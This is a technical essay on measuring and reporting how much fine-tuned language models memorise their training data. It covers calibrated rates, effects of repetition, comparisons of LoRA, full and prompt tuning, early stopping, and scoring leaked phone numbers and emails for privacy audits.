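If the 500 tickets are instead a random draw from 50,000, the raw share is an estimate too. Its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 9.3% to 15.2%. Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from both ends to get an interval for the calibrated rate, here 4.3% to 10.2%. This treats the threshold as fixed, and including the uncertainty from the controls widens the interval to roughly 3% to 11%. Testing more training pairs reduces only part of this uncertainty, so a developer with 199 controls and 5,000 tested pairs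 would do better to add controls.

A result of zero needs an interval as well. Suppose a developer tests 100 random questions from a set of 10,000 and gets no flags. If the test would flag a share $p$ of the whole set, the chance of seeing no flags is about $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 3\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, and it still allows about 300 flagged pairs in the full set. When none of $n$ random questions is flagged, the bound is approximately $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 questions with no flags. The calculation does not work for hand-picked questions, and it covers only pairs that this test would flag.

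### Why a mean score hides the danger

Some developers report the average similarity score instead of, or alongside, a flagged share. A sample with five copied tickets can still average 0.30, and in real models the longest matches can be many times as long as the average match.

*Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* describes Llama 3.1 8B after up to 100 epochs of LoRA fine-tuning on 9,723 medical question-and-answer pairs. The score is the number of consecutive words the model gets right immediately after the prompt. The average was low, but the longest match was 16 words. In a random sample of 455 pairs, the longest match was more likely to be 8 words than 16, because a sample of that size has only a 4.7% chance of including any particular pair.

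The lengths of the matches roughly followed a geometric distribution. If the model gets each next word right with probability $p$, regardless of how many it has already got right, the chance of matching at least $n$ words is $p^n$. For $p=0.5$, the average match is one word, yet about one pair in 1,000 matches ten words or more. The longest match would typically be about 9 words among 455 pairs and 13 among 9,723. A long tail can therefore arise without any unusual samples, and may also appear in answers to held-out questions. The developer should compare the highest training scores with the highest held-out scores before treating the training scores as memorisation.

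The tail of long matches also depends on the rest of the training data. The experimenters mixed 200 of the medical pairs into a general-purpose dataset of the same size and fine-tuned on the mixture. The longest match in the mixture exceeded 40 words after ten epochs and 50 words after 100. The same 200 pairs also had significantly different match lengths in the two settings. If a developer adds new data and fine-tunes again, the old flagged share no longer applies, even to the old pairs.

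The average length of matching text can fail to distinguish a model trained on particular articles from one trained on other text. Ishihara and Takahashi (2024), in *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Japanese newspaper articles. They prompted the models with the opening of 1,000 articles and counted how many characters of the continuation matched. After 60 epochs, the average was 0.87 characters and the longest match was 48. A larger model trained on Wikipedia and web text had almost the same average, 0.88, but its longest match was only 18.

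### Splitting the share by repetition

A single flagged share can also combine groups with very different rates. The clearest evidence comes from the November 2026 audit by Noor and colleagues, which planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other examples. Of the planted values, 200 appeared once, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times. The audit kept another 1,000 values out of training as a reference for measuring membership signals.

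The experimenters fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters, each three times with different random seeds. They counted an extraction if the planted value appeared anywhere in the greedy output. A model is very unlikely to guess a complete phone number or email address, so the extraction rates need little correction for false positives.

| Model | 1 time | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times | All values |
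|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% | 7.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% | 5.4% |

For LLaMA, the combined figure is 831 extractions in 2,400 attempts, or 34.6%. The model reproduced none of the values that appeared once and all of those that appeared 50 times, so the combined rate describes neither group. It also depends on the mix of groups the experimenters chose. A company might have 1,000 customers, of whom 900 appear once in the data, 90 appear five times and 10 appear 50 times. With the same LLaMA rates, the combined share would be only 2.5%, but the model would still reproduce the details of all ten customers in the last group.

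The second experiment by Noor and colleagues used the same 50 values at every repetition level. Gemma-2-2B's extraction rate rose from 0% for one appearance to 36% for five, 90% for ten, 95% for 20 and 98% for 50. Repetition itself therefore had a very large effect, at least in this model.

A combined share can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Gradient clipping limits how much any one sample can change the weights in a training step. With clipping, LLaMA's combined rate fell from 34.6% to 15.2%, but the model still reproduced every value that appeared 50 times. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised the rate for those values from 61.7% to 83.3%.

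DP-SGD clips the training updates and also adds random noise to them. With it, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded across all models and groups, but some models became much less accurate. LLaMA's accuracy on a language-inference task was 81% with clipping alone and 47% with DP-SGD.

Noor and colleagues warn that zero extractions under their attacks does not mean extraction is impossible. The 9,600 attempts are also less informative than 9,600 independent tests, because they test the same 800 values three times on each of four models. Only 80 of those values appeared 50 times. For a random sample of 80, zero extractions would still be consistent with an extraction rate of up to 3.7%.

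Other training setups may produce higher rates than those in the table. In a separate audit, with training settings chosen for each model, Gemma-3-1B reproduced 29.8% of the values that appeared only once. The standard deviation across its three runs was 20 percentage points, so the flagged share from one training run doesn't reliably predict the share in the next.

Other ways of splitting the data can matter too. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) found that models leaked identifiers about three times as strongly from code as from prose, and recommends reporting extraction for each document rather than one aggregate figure. For support tickets, the provider could separate short answers from long ones, or billing questions from technical ones, if each group is large enough to give a useful interval.

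### What "high-risk" means

A similarity score measures only how closely one answer resembles another, which isn't enough to call a flagged pair "high-risk". Risk depends on how likely someone is to get the text out of the model and how much harm that would do.

The high-risk label can be reasonable for a narrower purpose. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied how AI fiction differs from human fiction. They had a language model write a prompt for each of about 10,000 published stories, then had five models write new stories from those prompts. Passages copied from memory could have distorted the comparison, so they checked each new story against the human original. They labelled a pair high-risk if the two stories shared at least one run of 13 words, after allowing for overlap with other human stories.

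This check flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons, or 0.70% of generated stories. Only 73 pairs met a stricter standard for near-verbatim overlap, which included a shared run of at least 30 tokens. Because of the flags, Russell and colleagues excluded a larger share of prompts, 169 of 10,139, or 1.67%.

Thirteen shared words are a tiny part of a story thousands of words long, and they could have come from the prompt, which a model wrote from the original story. Russell and colleagues call the check a sensitivity analysis, not proof that a model saw a particular story in training. They used it to test whether their results depended on the suspicious cases. When they removed the flagged prompts, the $F_1$ score of their main classifier for telling human from AI stories changed only from 93.18% to 93.23%. A loose threshold is fine for this purpose because a false flag only means discarding a prompt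 unnecessarily.

The strongest matches included *The Yellow Wallpaper*, *Heart of Darkness* and *The Call of Cthulhu*, stories that publishers have reprinted many times. Reproducing them could distort a study of AI fiction, but it reveals no private information. Similarly, in support tickets, a harmless answer such as "Restart the router and wait two minutes" can score 1.00, while an answer containing a customer's phone number can score 0.85 and escape the flag.

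"High-similarity" would be a more accurate label than "high-risk". The developer can read the flagged answers, or search them for names and numbers, and report separately how many contain something sensitive. Searching the unflagged answers for the same details is also worthwhile.

### What to report with the percentage

The provider could publish its result like this:

| Item | Invented example |
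|---|---|
| Numerator and denominator | 60 flags among 500 training pairs, the whole fine-tuning set |
| Model | One training run, three epochs |
| Prompts and decoding | Exact training questions, one greedy answer each |
| Score and threshold | ROUGE-L recall above 0.89 |
| Controls | 199 tickets, drawn at random before fine-tuning |
| False-positive rate | 5%, or 25 flags expected without memorisation |
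| Calibrated rate | 7%, with a range of 3.6% to 9.6% from uncertainty about the threshold |
| Highest scores | 9 of 500 training pairs and 1 of 199 controls scored 1.00 |
| Repetition | 41 flags among 440 tickets from customers with one ticket; 19 among 60 from customers with several |
| Sensitive content | 9 of the 60 flagged answers contain a name, phone number or address |

A developer who tested only a sample should also report how they drew it and give a confidence interval for the raw share. If there were no held-out questions, the developer should state that the false-positive rate and the calibrated rate are unknown, because readers will otherwise tend to assume that every flag marks a memorised record.

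## What studies of fine-tuned models have measured

Few published studies report their results in that form. Most compare a fine-tuned model with the untuned one. Few of the studies that score generated text use held-out questions, and several studies never ask the model a training question. Readers therefore can't compare the percentages directly, though a few findings hold across very different designs.

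### Exam questions with a missing option

Li and colleagues built a test from training questions in two medical multiple-choice question sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. They removed one of each question's four options at random, showed the model the question and the three remaining options, and asked it to supply another. The model passes if its option is identical to the one removed.

| Fine-tuned model | MedQA, untuned | MedQA, fine-tuned | MedMCQA, untuned | MedMCQA, fine-tuned |
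|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | 5.30% | 7.30% | 12.44% | 13.70% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B, original | 5.30% | 17.25% | 12.44% | 18.52% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B, reproduced | 5.30% | 7.75% | 12.44% | 14.22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.45% | 9.35% | 14.22% | 20.99% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.15% | 18.76% | 11.27% | 16.50% |

The untuned models often pass because many options are easy to guess. If the remaining options are stage 1, stage 2 and stage 4, the missing one is probably stage 3. On MedMCQA, Meditron-7B supplies 13.70% of the removed options, but the untuned model supplies 12.44%. The difference is 1.26 percentage points, less than a tenth of Meditron-7B's score.

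Even the increase may not be due to memorisation. About a quarter of the removed options are correct answers, and fine-tuning raised Meditron-7B's accuracy on unseen MedQA questions from 27% to 47%. If that improvement carried over fully to naming a missing correct answer, the pass rate would rise by about 5 points without any memorisation, more than the 2-point rise measured on MedQA. The improvement can't carry over fully, because producing an option word for word is harder than picking it from a list. Distinguishing memorisation from improved accuracy would require a control with options removed from held-out questions.

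The untuned baseline for the first three rows is also a problem. It is Llama-2-Chat 7B, but Meditron and PMC-LLaMA were also trained on medical literature before their fine-tuning, and PMC-LLaMA-13B is almost twice as large. The comparison for gpt-oss-20B is cleaner because it uses the same model before and after fine-tuning. The model's pass rate rose by 4.6 points on MedQA and 5.2 on MedMCQA.

The developers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 also have not published their fine-tuning data, which may already include these questions. Li and colleagues therefore added the first LLaMA chat model, whose fine-tuning data is public and contains neither question set. It passed 2.80% of the time on MedQA and 6.04% on MedMCQA. They consider it the more realistic baseline, but it is an older model and may simply know less medicine.

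The original PMC-LLaMA, which its developers released already fine-tuned, is the clearest case of memorisation. When Li and colleagues prompted it with the first 50 tokens of MedMCQA samples, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from 18.92% of them, compared with 0.03% for the untuned model. When they fine-tuned PMC-LLaMA themselves on the same questions, the rate was 0.01%, so fine-tuning on the same data can produce very different amounts of memorisation. They suspect that the original developers trained for too long, which would also fit the model's repetitive and invented answers to other prompts.

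### Patient records

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 and Med-Llama-3, a version with extra medical training, on 10,000 records of patients admitted through a hospital's emergency department. Each training question contains the patient's history and laboratory results, and the training answer is a list of diagnoses. To test memorisation, they gave the model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a record and checked the continuation for a run of at least 30 matching tokens. The test therefore mostly measured leakage of the training questions, which contain far more private detail than the diagnoses.

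With 50 tokens of context, fine-tuning raised Med-Llama-3's rate from 0% to 4.63%. With 500 tokens, the rate rose from 8.82% to 30.52%. The untuned model is very unlikely to have seen these records, so its 8.82% probably comes from predictable text, such as standard phrases and passages that repeat the prompt. Some of the remaining 22 points may come from learning the hospital's writing style rather than memorizing records, because the comparison is with untuned models and not with unseen records from the same hospital.

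Li and colleagues then searched 10,000 outputs of the fine-tuned Llama 3 for protected health information, the American legal term for details that can identify a patient. A program picked out candidates, and the researchers checked each against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

This is strong evidence that the model's outputs contain real identifying details, but it does not mean that 3,192 patients were exposed. One output can contain several details, and some of the names may belong to doctors. One of the paper's examples is the signature on an imaging report, which a model could learn as a stock phrase if the same doctor signed hundreds of reports. The paper also gives no count for the untuned model, which might get some ages right by guessing.

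Li and colleagues then read 200 outputs for sensitive content outside the usual legal definition and found 98 instances: 36 concerned test results or medication, 34 family relationships, 19 a history of alcohol or drug use, and 9 hospitals or doctors. The instances vary in seriousness, and 32 only mention that a relative had provided the medical history. They also found 30 identifying details that the program had missed, including 23 mentions of the patient's gender. All 200 outputs had a ROUGE-L score above 0.2, so the rate of 98 per 200 does not apply to the full 10,000.

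### Beneficial, uninformative and harmful memorisation

To see what kind of text the models had memorised, Li and colleagues read 800 passages of 50 tokens that Meditron-7B had reproduced from its medical training corpora. In practice, their three types of memorised content cover the following:

- **Beneficial:** medical knowledge that the model ought to retain. The 800 passages included 118 with drug information, 39 on patient care and 28 on biomedical concepts.
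- **Uninformative:** boilerplate. A single website's disclaimer accounted for 192 passages, almost half of the 400 that came from clinical guidelines.
- **Harmful:** patients' details, clinical notes copied word for word, and the removed exam options.

The harmful type combines two problems. Reproducing a removed exam option suggests that the model's exam results may overstate its medical ability, but it doesn't invade anyone's privacy. Reproducing a patient's drug history is a privacy problem however well the model performs. A developer concerned about privacy should count these separately.

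Fine-tuning leaves much of the memorisation from earlier training in place. Meditron-7B reproduced 50-token runs from 8.85% of the clinical guidelines before it was fine-tuned on exam questions, and from 7.90% afterwards. A developer who checks only the fine-tuning set would miss private text that the model memorised in earlier training.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Wang and Li concluded that LoRA greatly reduces memorisation compared with full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers published years after GPT-2's release, generated 1,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt, and compared these with the fine-tuning set. Many texts from the fully fine-tuned models had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to some training sample, but very few from the LoRA models did.

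Repeating the samples widened the gap between the fully fine-tuned model and the LoRA models. Wang and Li kept the dataset size constant, so 1,000 rows could hold 1,000 different samples once each or 50 samples 20 times each. When each sample appeared 20 times, a plagiarism detector classified more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's texts as paraphrases of training samples. For the LoRA models, that share stayed near zero, and typical similarities were 0.4 to 0.5.

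Wang and Li let their model write about anything, whereas Noor and colleagues gave a LoRA-tuned LLaMA model the text that came before each planted email address and phone number. This difference may explain why the model in Noor and colleagues' audit reproduced every planted value that appeared 50 times. A model that has memorized Dana Whitlock's extension may never output it unless someone asks about the router. Wang and Li's 1,000 texts could also cover at most a tenth of a 10,000-sample training set, even if each reproduced a different sample. Their experiment is good evidence that LoRA models rarely reproduce training data unprompted, but it does not show how they respond to training questions. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) uses a design much closer to the developer's test. It treats each question as a unique key and requires greedy decoding to return the exact training answer.

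Wang and Li also argue that LoRA keeps most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Their results on ChatDoctor, a dataset of patients' questions and doctors' replies, support this only weakly. GPT-2's ROUGE-L score was 0.081 before fine-tuning, 0.080 to 0.084 after full fine-tuning and 0.081 to 0.082 after LoRA. Neither method changed the score much, so it can't show that LoRA learnt the task as well as full fine-tuning did while memorising less.

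When Wang and Li fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on ChatDoctor with LoRA, the median similarity to the training data was lower than for the untuned model. The untuned model had not memorised any of this data, so the median must depend heavily on something other than memorisation, such as the topic or style of the texts. The highest scores are more informative. A few texts exceeded 0.8 when the scaling factor, which sets the strength of the LoRA update, was twice the rank $r$. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five texts exceeded 0.8.

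The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may also have favoured LoRA. Wang and Li give a single rate of 0.0002 for their GPT-2 comparison. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) used 0.0002 for LoRA but 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. At the same rate, full fine-tuning may fit the training data much more closely than LoRA.

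LoRA has enough capacity to memorise, so something else must keep it from doing so. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token is one of 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence contains $64\times\log_2 2048=704$ bits of information. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model can't encode them in fewer bits by learning general patterns. If a sequence takes only 104 bits to encode with the trained model, the model must have stored the other 600. As a check, they applied the same measure to 1,024 unseen sequences, and the average amount apparently stored never exceeded 0.25 bits per sequence.

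LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small model, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, LoRA with $r = 1$ on all linear layers trains about 550,000 parameters and stored 2.22 bits in each, or 1.2 million bits in total. A random ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits, so about 37,000 would fit. This is an overestimate, because the model would also have to store which customer each phone number belongs to, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use all of its capacity for memorisation. A support dataset with 500 phone numbers would still easily fit.

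The amount also depends on which matrices LoRA modifies. A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. With almost equal numbers of trained parameters, Tan and colleagues measured 2.27 bits per parameter when they applied LoRA to the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.53 when they applied it to the attention layers. Wang and Li describe LoRA as a method that modifies the attention layers, so the low rates they report may not hold when developers apply it to the whole model.

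Results differ even within the attention layers. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 reports of drug side effects and tested whether membership inference could distinguish them from unseen reports. The score was 0.80 when LoRA modified the value matrix, which determines what information passes between tokens, and 0.68 when it modified the query or key matrix, which determine where that information comes from. Chance would be 0.50. Quadrupling the rank raised the value matrix's score only to 0.83, so in this experiment the choice of matrix mattered more than the size of the update.

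The layout of the training data can affect how much a model memorises. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA memorised far less when many short samples were joined into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. With separate sequences of 25 tokens, 20 epochs of LoRA produced substantial memorisation. Joining samples may reduce memorisation because it leads to fewer training steps per epoch.

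Tan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, so it never trains directly on the training answer. Some training answers contained planted secrets. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, it stored none, because it almost never guessed a secret and so wasn't rewarded for one. Developers who fine-tune on question-and-answer pairs usually use the ordinary method, which leaks more.

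### Training only the output layer

Some developers train only a model's output layer, or head, which turns its internal calculations into token probabilities. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that this caused by far the most memorisation, but Wang and Li found that it caused almost none.

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared fine-tuned GPT-2 models with similar validation perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Their membership attack identified 81.6% of the training samples when only the head was trained and 19.2% when the full model was. Since the attack allows up to 10% false positives, 19.2% is not far above what guessing could achieve.

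They also planted 50 copies of the sentence "the secret number is 940955" and ranked the number by probability among all million possible six-digit numbers. On a set of Enron emails, it ranked about 570th after they trained the head and about 370,000th after full fine-tuning. On two of the three datasets, it ranked even higher after they trained large adapters than after they trained the head. Adapters are extra modules inserted between the model's layers.

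The two papers can both be right because they measured different things. Suppose an untuned model gives a training answer a probability of one in a billion, and fine-tuning raises it to one in a million. This 1,000-fold increase is a clear signal for a membership attack, but someone who samples 1,000 texts has only a 0.1% chance of seeing that answer. Likewise, greedy decoding would never output a secret that ranks 570th.

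Wang and Li suggest instead that membership attacks miss many memorised samples. This could explain why Mireshghallah and colleagues found little memorisation after full fine-tuning, but not why they found so much after training the head. The training also differed, since Wang and Li trained the last two transformer layers as well as the head in their "head-only" models.

The metric can't be the whole explanation, because Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) also used membership inference in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* and found that the attack worked best after full fine-tuning. For Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, the attack scored 0.9999 after full fine-tuning, 0.889 after training of the head and 0.787 after LoRA, where 0.5 is chance. They trained every model for five epochs with the same settings, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues matched the models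 by perplexity. Full fine-tuning may therefore have scored higher simply because it fitted the training data more closely in those five epochs.

The ranking can also change during training. Slack and Al Moubayed trained different numbers of the top layers of Llama 3 8B and measured partial copying of samples that the model later memorised. Training more layers reduced the copying in the first few epochs but increased it in later ones. Developers should therefore compare methods at the point where each model performs well enough to release.

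### Training a prompt instead of the weights

Hou and colleagues also tested three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Prompt tuning and P-tuning learn a few vectors that the model processes as if they were extra tokens before the question. Prefix tuning adds similar vectors inside every attention layer. The table shows membership results for Llama 2 7B after five epochs. Each score is the chance that the attack ranks a random training sample above a random unseen one.

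| Method | WebNLG (facts to sentences) | Wikitext (Wikipedia) | XSum (news summaries) | Perplexity on Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 9.03 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 8.27 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 11.04 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 7.96 |
| P-tuning | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 7.59 |

On Wikitext and XSum, the attack did little better than chance against the three prompt-based methods. Prefix tuning had the worst perplexity on Wikitext, so the attack may have done poorly there because the model had learnt nothing. That is unlikely to explain the result for P-tuning, which had the best perplexity of all the methods on Wikitext.

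Hou and colleagues' explanation is that a learnt prompt can shift the model's attention towards abilities it already has, but can't change how the model processes the text itself. Another likely reason is that a learnt prompt has little room to store individual samples. Prompt tuning of this model trains eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers in total. Tan and colleagues measured 0.19 bits stored per number for prompt tuning on a much smaller model. If that figure held here, the whole prompt could store about 6,200 bits, or fewer than 200 phone numbers.

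Some of the high scores may not be due to memorisation. The attack in the table relies on how well the fine-tuned model predicts each sample. A second attack subtracts how well the model predicted that sample before fine-tuning. On WebNLG, this reduced the score for the output layer from 0.90 to 0.68, perhaps because the training samples were easier to predict even before fine-tuning. On Wikitext, it made almost no difference.

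All these results concern membership, and Hou and colleagues leave extraction to future work. A developer can reasonably expect less verbatim copying from a learnt prompt, but should still check the model with the training questions.

### Differences between tasks

Zeng and colleagues were the first to systematically compare memorisation across fine-tuning tasks. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small model from 2019, and ran their prefix test with a plagiarism detector on 10,000 training inputs for each task.

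| Task | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| Classifying film reviews | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The untuned model's rate is already well over half the summarisation rate, so dialogue shows the larger relative increase. To check that the differences weren't due to the datasets alone, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on one set of clothing reviews for two tasks. The model that learnt to summarise the reviews memorised more than the one that learnt to classify them.

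They suggest that a model memorises more when the task requires more of the input. A few words are often enough to recognise a negative review, whereas a summary needs details from the whole text. The attention patterns fit this idea, since the models spread their attention evenly over the input in summarisation and dialogue, and concentrated it on a few words in classification and question answering. The explanation is plausible, but a pattern across a handful of tasks can't establish the cause.

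The low rate for question answering is little reassurance for the developer of a support chatbot that answers from memory, because in that task the model finds the answer in a passage in the prompt. Such a chatbot is closer to the medical dialogue task. After fine-tuning, only 0.02% of the dialogue results were verbatim copies, while 5.09% were paraphrases that the detector was less sure about, so an exact-match test would have found almost nothing.

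In newer experiments by Slack and Al Moubayed, the tasks ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were much smaller. They fully fine-tuned models on at most 5,000 samples and tested whether greedy decoding reproduced 20 tokens after a prompt of 12 to 20 tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 14.4% for question answering, 18.5% for summarisation and 20.9% for following instructions. The models were larger, and repeated training on so few samples encourages memorisation. But the main results include no rates for untuned models, so some of these matches may be predictable text.

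### Model size

With full fine-tuning, larger models memorise more. In the experiments by Slack and Al Moubayed, the average rate rose from 12.2% for the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia to 21.8% for the 12-billion version, and reached 25.7% for Llama 3 70B. Zeng and colleagues found that memorisation increased with model size for summarisation and dialogue but not for classification or question answering.

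LoRA results are less consistent. Wang and Li found that model size had almost no effect. Hou and colleagues found membership scores close to chance for all four sizes of GPT-2 and for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but a score of 0.79 for Llama 2 7B. They suspect that LoRA needs a large enough update before it memorises much. A near-chance score on a small test model is therefore poor evidence that a larger model fine-tuned on the same data will be safe.

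### When memorisation begins

To try to avoid memorisation, developers often stop training when the model stops improving on validation data, which is kept out of training. Several experiments show that this is too late to prevent it. In Li and colleagues' experiment with hospital records, the memorisation rate had risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh, when the rate was 7.5%. By the tenth epoch, accuracy had fallen and the rate had reached 11.6%.

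Mireshghallah and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2. During a middle phase of training, validation perplexity hardly changed, but the membership attack identified more and more training samples. Zeng and colleagues measured dialogue rates of 1.6% after one epoch, 3.3% after three, 6.2% after five and 8.3% after ten. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* also reports the effect in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words instead of generating one token after another. Extraction almost always failed before the model was fine-tuned on Enron emails. After five epochs of fine-tuning, 18% to 35% of the extracted candidates were correct, depending on the method.

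Slack and Al Moubayed looked for an earlier warning sign of memorisation by calculating, after every epoch, the share of four-, five- and six-token runs from the training text that also appeared in the model's output. This share was usually much higher for samples that the model would reproduce verbatim one epoch later than for those it never memorised. This suggests stopping training once the average share exceeds 20%.

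They compared the rule with two changes to the training objective. One penalises the model for becoming much more confident about a run of tokens than the untuned model was. The other, Goldfish loss, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the objective. The table shows averages over six models.

| Method | Samples memorised | Loss of task performance |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 18.4% | – |
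| Stopping at a score of 20% | 8.3% | 7.8 |
| Penalty on confident runs | 5.5% | 5.0 |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2 |

Stopping early more than halved memorisation and needs no change to the training method, but it reduced performance the most. The penalty reduced memorisation more and performance less, but it requires running the untuned model alongside the one in training. Its advantage may come partly from how the test works. The penalty discourages long runs of familiar tokens, and the test counts only exact matches of 20 tokens. A model that changes one word in a customer's record would pass, even if it still reveals the phone number.

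## Memorised data that a similarity score misses

If a model repeats a customer's record with one word changed, an exact-match test will miss it, but a similarity score will usually detect it. Other leaks get low similarity scores, and some memorised text never appears in the model's replies.

### One phone number in a long answer

Suppose one of the internet provider's tickets has this training answer, which is 40 words long if the phone number counts as one word:

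> Thank you for contacting us today. Your engineer will visit on Tuesday between nine and twelve. Please make sure that someone over eighteen is at home. We will ring you on 07700900123 about half an hour before the engineer arrives.

| Reply | Phone number | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| "The number on your account is 07700900123." | Correct | 0.08 |
| The training answer word for word, except that the number ends in 456 | Wrong | 0.98 |

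Only three words of the first reply appear in the same order in the training answer. The provider's calibrated threshold of 0.89 misses it and flags the second reply, which gives the wrong number. Using $F_1$ instead of recall hardly helps, because the first reply still scores only 0.13.

This dilution gets worse as answers get longer. In an answer of $m$ words, a one-word detail accounts for $1/m$ of the recall. A reply that gets only that word wrong scores above a threshold of 0.89 whenever the answer has ten words or more.

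In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tried to recover facts about two of TOFU's fictional authors from models trained to forget them. A language model acting as judge scored each reply for leakage from 0 to 1. One author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. A model replied that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored the reply 0.739. Both occupations are wrong, but the reply repeats 11 of the training answer's 14 words.

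The same model correctly disclosed how the second author, Nikolai Abilov, identifies, then repeated a long string of disclaimers. That reply scored 0.190, just below the threshold of 0.2. A third reply reproduced an entire training answer word for word after a short opening phrase and scored 0.412. Any threshold between 0.412 and 0.739 would flag the reply with the invented parents but miss the verbatim copy.

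These cases come from one annotator's audit of ten hand-picked replies, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. The judge's scores correlated at 0.924 with ROUGE-L over 1,280 replies, which suggests that they also mostly reflected shared words.

### Scoring the sensitive detail alone

The remedy for dilution is to compare only the sensitive detail. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, do this with a measure they call ParrotScore. If $s_2$ is the true detail and $s_1$ is the model's output,

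$$\mathrm{ParrotScore}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(s_1,s_2)}{|s_2|}$$

Here Lev is the number of character edits and $|s_2|$ is the length of the detail. If the output is longer than the detail, the program compares the detail with every stretch of the output of the same length and keeps the highest score, so the surrounding text can't lower the result. In the example above, the reply with the correct phone number scores 1.00 and the reply with the wrong one scores 0.73, because eight of its eleven digits match.

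Subramani and colleagues tested Pythia models on 483 hand-checked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the models' training corpus. They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens preceding the address or number and used greedy decoding. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models reproduced the address or number in full, which is a ParrotScore of 1.

| Detail | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B |
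|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| US phone numbers | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All | 2.7% | 13.6% |

The larger model's phone number rates are based on only two of 61 numbers and four of 81, so they are weak evidence that phone numbers are safer than email addresses. These models also had not been fine-tuned, and a model fine-tuned for several epochs on a small set of tickets could behave very differently.

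Partial scores are harder to interpret. Subramani and colleagues point out that even an output scoring 0.1 can reveal something, since an email address ending in ".nl" indicates a country. They also found that models reproduced area codes five times as often as full phone numbers. But a model might infer an area code from a town named in the prompt, and any two ten-digit numbers are likely to share some digits. With only ten tokens of prompt, the largest model still averaged 0.34. To know how much of that score comes from memorisation, a developer would need the average for details that the model never saw.

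The developer also has to find the sensitive details before scoring them. Software can search for patterns, but it makes mistakes. Subramani and colleagues estimate from a hand-checked sample that only about 22% of the strings their detector marked as phone numbers in the corpus were real ones. The false matches included 2147483647, which begins with the Dallas area code but is a limit on the size of integers in many programs. A diagnosis or a family dispute has no fixed pattern, so a person or another language model would have to mark it.

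### Near copies that one greedy answer misses

Even a score computed on the right part of the reply misses a memorised answer if the model gives a different reply during the test. Sampling repeatedly finds some of these answers. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how many more passages count as extractable when near copies and less likely continuations are included.

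One study tested whether OLMo 2 32B could continue each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data for 50 tokens. A near copy differs from the original by at most five token edits.

| | The greedy answer matches | A match has a probability of at least 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Near copy | 1.62% | 2.57% |

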